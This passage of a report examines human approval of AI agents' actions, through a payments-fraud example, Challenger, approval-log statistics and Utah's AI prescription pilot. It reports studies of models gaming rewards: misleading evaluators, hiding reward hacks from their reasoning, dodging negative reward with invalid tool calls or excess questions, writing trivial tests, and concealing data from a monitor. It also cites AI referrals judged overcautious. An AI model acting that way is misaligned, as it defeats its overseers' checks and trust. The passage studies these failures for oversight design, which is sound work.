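Baum and colleagues claim only that training of this kind can't favour the first version over the second, not that every trained model ends up like the second. Their argument is conceptual, and the evidence on actual models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for whether a model has come to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. They teach the model what its grader and another authority each like, and track which of them it tries to please at different stages of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo was rewarded for answers that software could check, not for human approval, so the result may not apply to models trained to win approval. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training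 pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually replace the simple d − f with an estimate from real training runs.

Two remedies follow from Baum and colleagues' argument. One is to make the worst actions unavailable, as the "never" tier does, so that compliance doesn't depend on what the model learned. The other, which they consider weaker, is to reward an honest report that a task cannot be finished. At the payments company, training should reward "I have held this invoice because nobody has phoned Lindqvist" as highly as a completed payment.

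### The feedback loop with tired reviewers

Training may lower a reviewer's catch rate, which this report has so far treated as fixed. In the process Mitchell and colleagues describe, a tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer treats that approval as a success, training makes such plans more common. The agent's summaries become more confident and its plans simpler on the surface. This makes them even easier to approve without thinking, so later approvals are weaker evidence than earlier ones.

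This result can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the clerk approves 95% of requests that omit an unfamiliar email and 60% of those that mention one. Omitting the email then raises the model's average reward by 0.35, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The model could learn to omit such emails from genuine invoices alone, then do the same with the Lindqvist payment.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop and argue for it without measuring it. Evidence supports some parts of it. Anthropic's testers caught less toward the end of a session, and Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers more readily when a competent argument came with them. But neither study trained an agent on the resulting approvals. To detect the loop, Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers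 show more signs of fatigue.

They accept that training on human preferences can be part of oversight, provided somebody audits the approvals against an independent measure of how well people review. Planted test requests could supply that measure. If the testers' figures applied to the clerk, training only on early-session approvals would raise the pressure against harm from 0.02 to 0.14, which is seven times as much but still weak. Even an attentive clerk could reward a misleading justification if the screen left out the fact that would expose it.

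### Models that learned to persuade

Earlier evidence suggests that training on human judgement can make models more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models with human feedback on question answering and programming, then had people judge the results. The models learned to persuade the evaluators even when giving wrong answers, although the researchers had not set out to train them to mislead.

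To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training, this time rewarding the model only for correct answers and only for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, training improved the model's answers but not its explanations, and evaluators who found an explanation unconvincing tended to choose "unsure".

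Approval rate can be a misleading way to judge a new version of an agent. If the payments company compared a model trained for correctness with one trained for approval, the clerk might well approve more requests from the model trained for approval, even though it was the worse of the two.

Persuasive AI output is still hard to judge, although the models in that study are now old and an agent that moves money differs from a model that answers questions. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind report that AI-generated evidence helped people check facts in AI output, but that adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy. A developer who collects approvals for training could therefore show reviewers the evidence and leave out the agent's argument for its proposal.

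### What a penalty on candour teaches

Training an agent on approvals may also change what it admits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied an automatic penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the model's solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

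If those features tracked shortcuts exactly, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model took without saying so would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement, because the shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was not part of any production model's training, and one small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

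A clerk can apply the same penalty without realising it. Suppose the clerk refuses payments when the justification mentions a doubt and approves them when it doesn't. A developer who trains the model on the whole request will then penalise mentioning the doubt as well as proposing the payment. The clerk should still refuse the payment, but the developer can apply the penalty only to the payment and not to the justification, or separately reward the model for disclosing problems that later checks confirm.

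### Composer and the value of asking

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on the way users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the next version. In a comparison between versions, code edits survived in users' projects 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

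The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid a bad score. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but this reward always favoured asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In an approval loop, the same incentive would lead an agent to send the reviewer more and more questions, which could cause the fatigue that makes approvals unreliable.

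Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such tricks easier to discover. A simulated test gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas a user with work to finish complains, so each trick in effect becomes a report of a bug in the reward. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls and endless questions, which users notice within minutes, but less so for a payment to a fraudster, which the clerk may willingly approve and learn was fraudulent three weeks later. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result.

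### Approval before the outcome

Training on approval can also make an agent safer, if people judge each step before anyone sees the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it. Suppose an agent writes "new account confirmed by phone" in Lindqvist's file on Monday, although nobody has phoned, and on Wednesday the clerk approves the payment because of the note. Training then reinforces the false note along with the payment, even though the clerk approved only the payment.

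Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training chooses an action to maximise the reward for the current step plus the expected rewards for all later ones:

r(now) + γ·r(next step) + γ²·r(the step after) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds a reviewer's forecast of how useful the step will be:

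r(now) + approval(now)

The agent can still carry out long plans, because the reviewer can give credit for a step that will help later. That credit comes from the reviewer's prediction, not from the later benefit itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. Wednesday's approval would therefore add nothing to the reward for Monday's note.

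The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings where a multi-step trick was available. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example with the same expected output every time, so that almost any code would pass. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA appeared less capable during training but did better on the thorough tests.

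In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helped to predict how the loan would perform, but a monitor penalised references to it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text in a form the monitor missed, and to use it in the decision. The third setting ran for more steps and used a much simpler agent, which moved blocks around a grid and earned rewards that depended on a camera. The agent learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. MONA prevented these tricks in all three settings without being able to detect them.

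The protection covers only schemes that need more than one step. An agent can still gain by making a single step look better than it is, and the proof doesn't remove its incentive to influence the reviewer rating that step. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its action before the rating can make this kind of cheating more likely. If the clerk believed the note in Lindqvist's file and rated it as useful, MONA would reinforce it just as ordinary training would.

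A drawback of MONA is that reviewers give no credit for good strategies they can't understand. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks from existing systems too limited to justify accepting this drawback, and recommended studying the method rather than using it immediately. In 2026, Shah and Farquhar still described its main benefit as removing the incentive for multi-step schemes that a reviewer would miss.

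The method therefore depends on the reviewer's foresight. In the experiments, better foresight produced better agents, and even noisy forecasts could work well. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a tired clerk mostly errs towards approval. The usual click at an approval gate also records only whether a payment may go ahead, whereas MONA requires an estimate of how much each step helps, including minor steps, such as editing a supplier's file, that the clerk may never see.

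Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step tricks could return when approval depended on outcomes. Suppose a company tried to correct a clerk's poor forecasts by turning the reward for Lindqvist's payment into a penalty once the supplier reported that the money never arrived. The agent would again have a reason to influence what people later learn, perhaps by filing the supplier's complaint where nobody would read it. The company can instead use the outcome to train the clerk. A clerk who has seen how the Lindqvist fraud worked can give a low rating to the next unconfirmed change of bank details, before any money moves.

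## Can an organisation's risk appetite be read from its approvals?

A reviewer who weighs a payment carefully before approving it shows something about how much risk they will accept. The payments company's board could therefore work out the company's revealed risk appetite from the clerk's log, at least in theory. This is difficult in practice because the clerk may not have read the requests, nobody knows what the refused payments would have led to, and the clerk's habits are not the company's policy.

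### Working backwards from decisions

A careful reviewer approves a payment when (1 − p)·B > p·L, where p is again the probability of harm, L the loss and B the benefit. When p is small, this condition is roughly B > p·L.

Suppose the clerk approves an €8,400 payment with a 1% chance of fraud and refuses a similar one with a 2% chance. The approval implies that paying on time is worth more than €84 to the clerk, and the refusal implies that it is worth less than €168. If the clerk also approves at 1.4% and refuses at 1.5%, the range narrows to between about €118 and €126. The clerk's revealed risk appetite for payments of this kind is then a chance of fraud between 1.4% and 1.5%.

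Inferring preferences from choices in this way is called inverse decision theory. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) gave the first statistical analysis of it in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They consider a person who repeatedly chooses between two options and can make two kinds of mistake. For the clerk, these are refusing a genuine payment and approving a fraudulent one. Only the ratio of their costs matters, so we can scale them to add up to 1. Refusing a genuine payment then costs c = B / (B + L), and approving a fraudulent one costs 1 − c. The clerk does best by refusing whenever the probability of fraud is at least c. If paying on time is worth €120, c is 120 / 8,520, or about 1.4%.

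An observer who knows the probability for each request can therefore look for the point where approvals turn into refusals. Let s be the share of requests whose probability is above the threshold c by no more than the desired margin of error, and suppose at least as many fall within the same margin below it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer then needs about 3.7 / s decisions to be 95% sure of finding c within that margin. If the margin is half a percentage point and one request in 100 falls within it on each side, about 370 decisions are enough. If only one in 1,000 does, it takes about 3,700, or 74 working days at 50 requests a day.

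Borderline cases are the most informative because reviewers with different preferences decide them differently. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of quarantining travellers during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so we can learn how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement only from less clear cases, such as a traveller with symptoms and no test result. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is clear-cut, no method can locate the decision-maker's threshold, however many decisions it uses. A board would therefore learn almost nothing about its risk appetite by looking at thousands of approved invoices from the regular stationer.

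The method can still work when a reviewer ignores some of the evidence, as when a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The number of decisions needed follows the same formula if the observer knows what the reviewer ignored, but can be much larger otherwise.

Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the reviewer minimises expected loss, but they acknowledge that neither is usually true in practice. If the clerk believes that a change of bank details carries a 0.1% risk of fraud when the real figure is 2%, the approval reflects that mistaken belief rather than a willingness to accept a 2% risk.

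### Approvals that nobody considered

Suppose the clerk approves four in five risky requests without reading them, and approves 30% of those they do read. Out of 100 risky requests, they approve 80 unread and 6 after a careful look, so the log shows an 86% approval rate. An analyst who took every approval as a considered decision would think this was the clerk's approval rate when paying attention, which is nearly three times too high.

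Planted test requests can help recover the 30%. Suppose the clerk refuses 20 of 100 planted requests. If the clerk refuses every planted request they read, they are reading about 20% of them. In the log, the clerk also refused 14% of the real risky requests. Those refusals must all come from the 20% that the clerk read, so the clerk refuses 14 / 20, or 70%, of the risky requests they read and approves the other 30%.

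This calculation assumes that the clerk reads planted requests as often as real ones and recognises every planted request they read. If the clerk recognises only four in five, they must be reading 25% of requests and approving 44% of the ones they read, rather than 30%.

Reviewers may also read some requests more often than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of practitioners said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 76.6% said they do so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A planted request from an unknown supplier could therefore get more attention than a real fraud that looks routine. If the clerk reads 20% of planted requests but only 16% of real ones, the true approval rate after reading is 12.5%, and the calculation greatly overstates the clerk's tolerance for risk.

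Chance also makes the estimate imprecise. If the clerk refuses 20 of 100 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for the reading rate runs from about 13% to 29%, so the share of risky requests that an attentive clerk would approve could be anywhere from 0% to about 52%. Planting 100 requests at one a week would take about two years.

### Refused payments have no outcomes

To work out the clerk's threshold, the board needs the probability of fraud for each kind of request. It would naturally estimate this from the outcomes of similar past payments, but the log has outcomes only for payments that went ahead.

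*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants whose behaviour the court can observe are not a random sample.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from advising a company that made small loans. He could use repayment records to check the software when it would have refused a loan that the company's loan officers had approved, but not when it would have approved one they had refused, because that loan was never made.

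The missing outcomes limit what anyone can conclude. Suppose the clerk refuses 20 payments averaging €2,000, and a proposed automatic rule would have approved 12 of them. Judging from the log alone, the rule's loss on those 12 could have been anything from nothing, if all were genuine, to €24,000, if all were fraudulent, which is almost half the board's annual limit.

Refused payments may not resemble approved ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending software on approved applicants gave a misleading measure of its accuracy for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a further complication, which is that the reviewer may have known something that is not in the record. If the reviewer refused a payment because the caller's voice sounded wrong,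 that payment could look identical in the log to an approved one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' partial solution, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a company assigns payment requests at random to two clerks, and one approves 98% while the other approves 90%. The lenient clerk's log will contain outcomes for some payments of the kind the strict clerk would have refused. A company with only one clerk can't make this comparison.

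Unlike a court, the payments company can check whether its refusals were right. Nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the clerk's decision doesn't affect whether a supplier such as Lindqvist really changed its bank account. The company could pick refused requests at random and phone the suppliers to check.

Even a complete record of outcomes would not show whether each decision was good, because an outcome also depends on luck, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out. A clerk who approves a payment with a 20% chance of fraud takes a large risk, even though four in five such payments would be legitimate.

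### Whose appetite does the log reveal?

Reviewers disagree most about the highest-stakes requests. In Wu and colleagues' study of data sharing, participants largely agreed about sharing their music history but were divided over account credentials, bank details and payment methods. The standard deviation for account credentials was 0.498. If "share" counts as 1 and "withhold" as 0, that corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46, compared with about 98 to 2 for music history.

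Combining the decisions of people who disagree can produce a threshold that none of them used. Suppose one clerk refuses payments with more than a 1% chance of fraud and another refuses those above 5%. If they share the work equally, half of the payments with a 3% chance of fraud will be approved, and an analyst reading the combined log might conclude that the company's limit is about 3%.

One person's decisions on the same case can also vary. *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions* reviews research by Dhami and Ayton on bail decisions in England and Wales, in which people sometimes decided a case differently when they saw it again moments later. The agreement between a person's two decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 to 0.69, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For someone who grants bail half the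 time, this would mean changing about 15% to 20% of decisions.

An approver whose decisions are easy to predict may be following a habit rather than judging each case carefully. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* presents data on American asylum judges. Those who granted asylum very often or very rarely were the easiest to predict. This is partly because a forecast of "grant" is usually right for a judge who nearly always grants. But judges with middling grant rates also held more hearings per case than those who rarely granted asylum, which suggests that they were gathering evidence rather than deciding at random.

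The clerk and the company also face different consequences. If Lindqvist complains about a late payment, the clerk takes the call, but if the money goes to a fraudster, the company loses €8,400. When a clerk approves doubtful payments to avoid complaints, the approvals reflect the pressures of the job rather than how much fraud the board will accept.

### How little one approval proves

A single approval is often weak evidence that an action is safe. Its strength depends on how much more often the reviewer approves harmless requests than harmful ones:

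odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × (share of harmful requests approved / share of harmless requests approved)

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a rough proxy for the approval rate of harmless requests. Dividing 0.864 by 0.97 gives 0.89, so the odds that a request is harmful are about 11% lower once it has been approved. If a reviewer approved only 10% of harmful requests, the ratio would be about 0.10 and the odds would be about 90% lower.

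The following table applies both ratios to the Lindqvist payment, using the invented figure of a one-in-fifty chance of fraud before review.

| Share of harmful requests the reviewer approves | Chance of fraud after an approval | Chance of fraud after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 38% |

An approval by the first reviewer lowers the expected loss only from €168 to €150. A refusal by the same reviewer is much stronger evidence, because it raises the odds of fraud more than fourfold.

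The two inputs come from different settings, and the 97% includes any harmful prompts that users saw. An approval would lower the odds that a prompt was harmful by about 13% if the testers approved 99% of harmless prompts, but by only 4% if they approved 90%.

Repeated approvals are weaker evidence that a kind of payment is safe than they seem. If the first reviewer's mistakes were independent from one approval to the next, ten approvals of the same kind of payment would cut the odds that it is harmful by about two-thirds. But a clerk who never opens the stationer's invoices makes the same mistake every time, so the tenth approval adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

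Software may nevertheless rely heavily on past approvals. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), changing the recorded decisions on three similar cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. When the model was warned that the records might be wrong, the increase was still 21.8 points.

### What a log can support

The log is more useful for measuring how much risk the company is taking than how much it wants to take. Suppose the clerk approves ten payments a month to changed bank accounts, averaging €8,400, and one in 50 such changes is fraudulent. The expected loss is €1,680 a month, or about €20,000 a year, which is 40% of the board's limit for all payments. This calculation requires no assumptions about whether or how the clerk weighed the risk, but it does depend on the estimated fraud rate, so the company should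 repeat it with other plausible values. At one in 25, these payments alone would use up 80% of the limit.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, made a similar comparison at seven large companies, using the companies' own risk measures instead of approval logs. According to ASIC's *Risk appetite statements*, companies consistently operated outside the limits their boards had set for compliance risk. At one company in September 2018, 41% of the measures for non-financial risks were outside the board's appetite, compared with 4% for financial risks. One non-financial risk had been outside appetite for 30 months in a row.

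ASIC regarded such long breaches as a sign that the board had tacitly accepted more risk than it had stated. They are stronger evidence than a clerk's approvals, because boards receive reports on these measures and have the authority to act on them. But ASIC found that most of the measures counted breaches that had already happened. The payments company could use its approval log to estimate expected losses and warn its board before any money went missing.

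The comparison requires a stated limit, which some organisations lack. One of the seven companies had no stated appetite for compliance risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Almost all scored below 10% on defining a risk tolerance, and the highest score was Meta's 22%. None expressed tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. An organisation without a stated limit might use its approval log as a substitute, which would let whoever answers the requests set its risk appetite by default.

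A log can also show disagreement. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group of cases, for example to check whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients differently. The payments company could do the same for each clerk or type of supplier. Comparing approval rates alone would be misleading, because a clerk who approves fewer payments may receive riskier ones. A fairer test is to give several people the same requests without showing them each other's answers.

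Suppose the clerk and the finance director each decide on the same 50 requests and disagree about nine, seven of which come from suppliers who have threatened to stop deliveries. The board couldn't tell from the log who is right, but it would know that it has to decide how much extra risk of fraud to accept to keep deliveries coming.

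## How do past approvals shift what an organisation accepts?

An organisation can come to accept more risk without anyone deciding that it should. Someone approves an exception, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the next unusual request seems reasonable because it resembles the exception. People start comparing each request with the last approval instead of the rule.

Suppose the finance director tells staff in January to phone suppliers before using new bank details. In February a haulage firm changes banks, but nobody answers its phone and its invoice is due that day. The clerk accepts a letter from the firm's bank instead, and the money arrives. In April the clerk accepts an email from another supplier's usual address, because it seems nearly as good as a letter. By October, when the Lindqvist email arrives from an unfamiliar address, the company has stopped making the calls. The clerk could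 defend each step, and the finance director doesn't know that staff no longer follow the rule. Software that learns from past approvals could relax the rule in the same way, but faster.

### Challenger

The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Engineers had first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but after studying it they concluded that the ring had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. When the damage recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

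The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the managers and engineers followed NASA's procedures for accepting a known risk and documented what they did. In 1985 NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the joint, then waived it flight after flight. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in weather much colder than on any earlier flight. After years of accepted damage, the burden was on them to prove that the joint would fail. They could not, and their managers overruled them.

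Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, describes criteria of "gradually decreasing strictness" in NASA's flight reviews. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for unexpected loads on a part that is working as designed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

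Feynman found that NASA had similarly loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident. At first, NASA would certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failure. American aviation rules counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit for one set of blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The earliest known cracks had appeared at that point, so the limit no longer included the factor of two. Finally, officials counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that replacing cracked blades between flights might be safe, but questioned how well anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly enough. The payments company could make its record look better in the same way if it stopped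 counting a wrong payment as a loss whenever the bank recalled the money.

The Challenger disaster is an imperfect guide to human approval of AI agents' actions. NASA's engineers examined each anomaly at length, whereas a clerk may spend six seconds on an agent's request. The case suggests that careful review alone doesn't stop an organisation from gradually accepting more risk. But it can't show how often relaxing a rule is a mistake, because people study Challenger for its disastrous outcome, and organisations that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right rarely become case studies.

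### Pressure from cost and workload

In "Risk management in a dynamic society" (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general reason why such steps tend to go in one direction. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push the work away from economic failure, staff look for ways to move it away from an unacceptable workload, and both pressures move it towards the limit of safe performance.

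At the payments company, the finance director sees the cost of review every month and the clerk feels every interruption, but fraud turns up only a few times a year. The phone calls can therefore stop even if nobody is careless.

Rasmussen also noted that several layers of protection can hide the erosion of each one. If the clerk skips a phone call, the bank may still notice that the account name doesn't match, so skipping the call seems harmless. The bank may be relaxing its own checks for the same reason. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible to the people working near it, rather than only urging them to be careful. The clerk's approval screen could show a running total of the company's losses against the board's €50,000 limit. His model illustrates the pressures but does not predict how fast an organisation will drift.

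### Why a clean record persuades too easily

If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance that 500 in a row all go right is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. The agent makes 500 payments in two and a half days, and a manager who sees no errors among them might reasonably feel reassured. Yet this error rate would cost the company €100,000 a year, twice the board's limit.

| True share of payments that go wrong | Chance of 500 clean payments in a row | Expected loss per year |
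|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | €10,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 78% | €50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | €100,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 37% | €200,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | €500,000 |

After n actions in a row without a loss, we can be 95% confident only that the loss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 500 actions, that is about 0.6%, which would cost the company €600,000 a year. The company would need about 6,000 payments without a loss, or 30 working days of payments, to show that its losses are probably within the board's limit.

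Showing that fraud is rare takes much longer for less common kinds of payment, and organisations often have the least experience of their riskiest actions. The company makes about ten payments a month to changed bank accounts. If one in 50 of these is fraudulent, there is a 55% chance that three months will pass without a fraud. Showing that the true rate is below one in 50 would take about 150 clean payments, or 15 months.

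These calculations assume that the company knows how each payment turned out and that conditions stay the same. Problems can take time to appear, as with the Lindqvist payment, which looked clean for three weeks. A new version of the agent's model or a new kind of fraud also makes the old record less relevant.

Luck affects which departments relax their approval rules. If ten departments use identical agents that make one bad payment in 1,000 on average, about six departments will have had no bad payments after 500 payments each. Those six may stop requiring approval, although their agents are no safer than those in the other four.

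Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the engineers' rate, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe, so the record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. The O-ring damage on earlier flights was much better evidence, but a count of safe landings left it out.

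### Are people giving agents more freedom?

Users of coding agents supervise them less closely as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The typical stretch of work between a user's messages stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

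Standing permissions have spread too, reaching about half of command-line users by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

These figures show that people are approving fewer actions one by one, but not that they are accepting more harm, because none of the figures measures harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual shift as a "steady accumulation of trust", but points out that Claude Code required approval of every action by default. Some users may just have changed the setting to what they had wanted from the start. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

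Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. According to The Decoder, Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with risk. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is also little use for a bank transfer, which happens almost instantly.

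Agents have also improved, and a better agent needs less supervision to keep risk at the same level. Suppose an agent proposes one harmful payment in 1,000 and a reviewer catches half of them, so one in 2,000 gets through. If the next version proposes only one in 2,000, the company could drop the review without letting more harmful payments through. Whether the company is accepting more risk therefore depends on the agent's error rate as well as the number of approvals, and few companies measure both.

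Letting an agent do more as evidence of its reliability builds up is often called earned autonomy. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, contains similar ideas (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its ten principles for managing the risks of agents include validated deployment and human oversight. For products that may affect users' mental health, it calls for real-world trials with a "cautious, graduated rollout", as in medicine.

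### A planned relaxation in Utah

Utah has tried earned autonomy with prescriptions. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 each through Doctronic, an AI service, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and it cannot renew controlled drugs.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

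The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is sensible because 250 good decisions about blood pressure drugs are little evidence about decisions on antidepressants. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%.

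The office says a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before supervision is relaxed, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". But the draft agreement lists only what to measure, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, and sets no pass marks. Without a figure fixed in advance, officials could decide that whatever rate the system had reached was good enough.

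Doctronic has also described a looser second phase than the agreement does. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. For 1,000 patients, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

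Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement counts every case in which either of two physicians sided with the AI. The second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first did not approve it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first physician approved, they might have objected to some of them.

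The physicians also based their judgments on information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in the public materials that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. If an important blood test is missing from the file, the physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

More recent figures, which Nonalgorithmic takes from local reporting, cover January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. The company reports no adverse events, but even 600 renewals without harm would only show that the rate of adverse events is probably below 0.5%. For at least the first seven months, a physician checked each renewal before it went out, so the record reflects the combined work of the AI and the physician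 and is weak evidence of what would happen without the physician.

Utah's regulators have tightened the pilot in other ways. They removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, mentions outside validation of the company's data. There is also pressure to loosen the pilot. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, because its physicians thought so many of the referrals were overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that state officials welcome overcaution in a new system and say they "aren't rushing" to reduce it.

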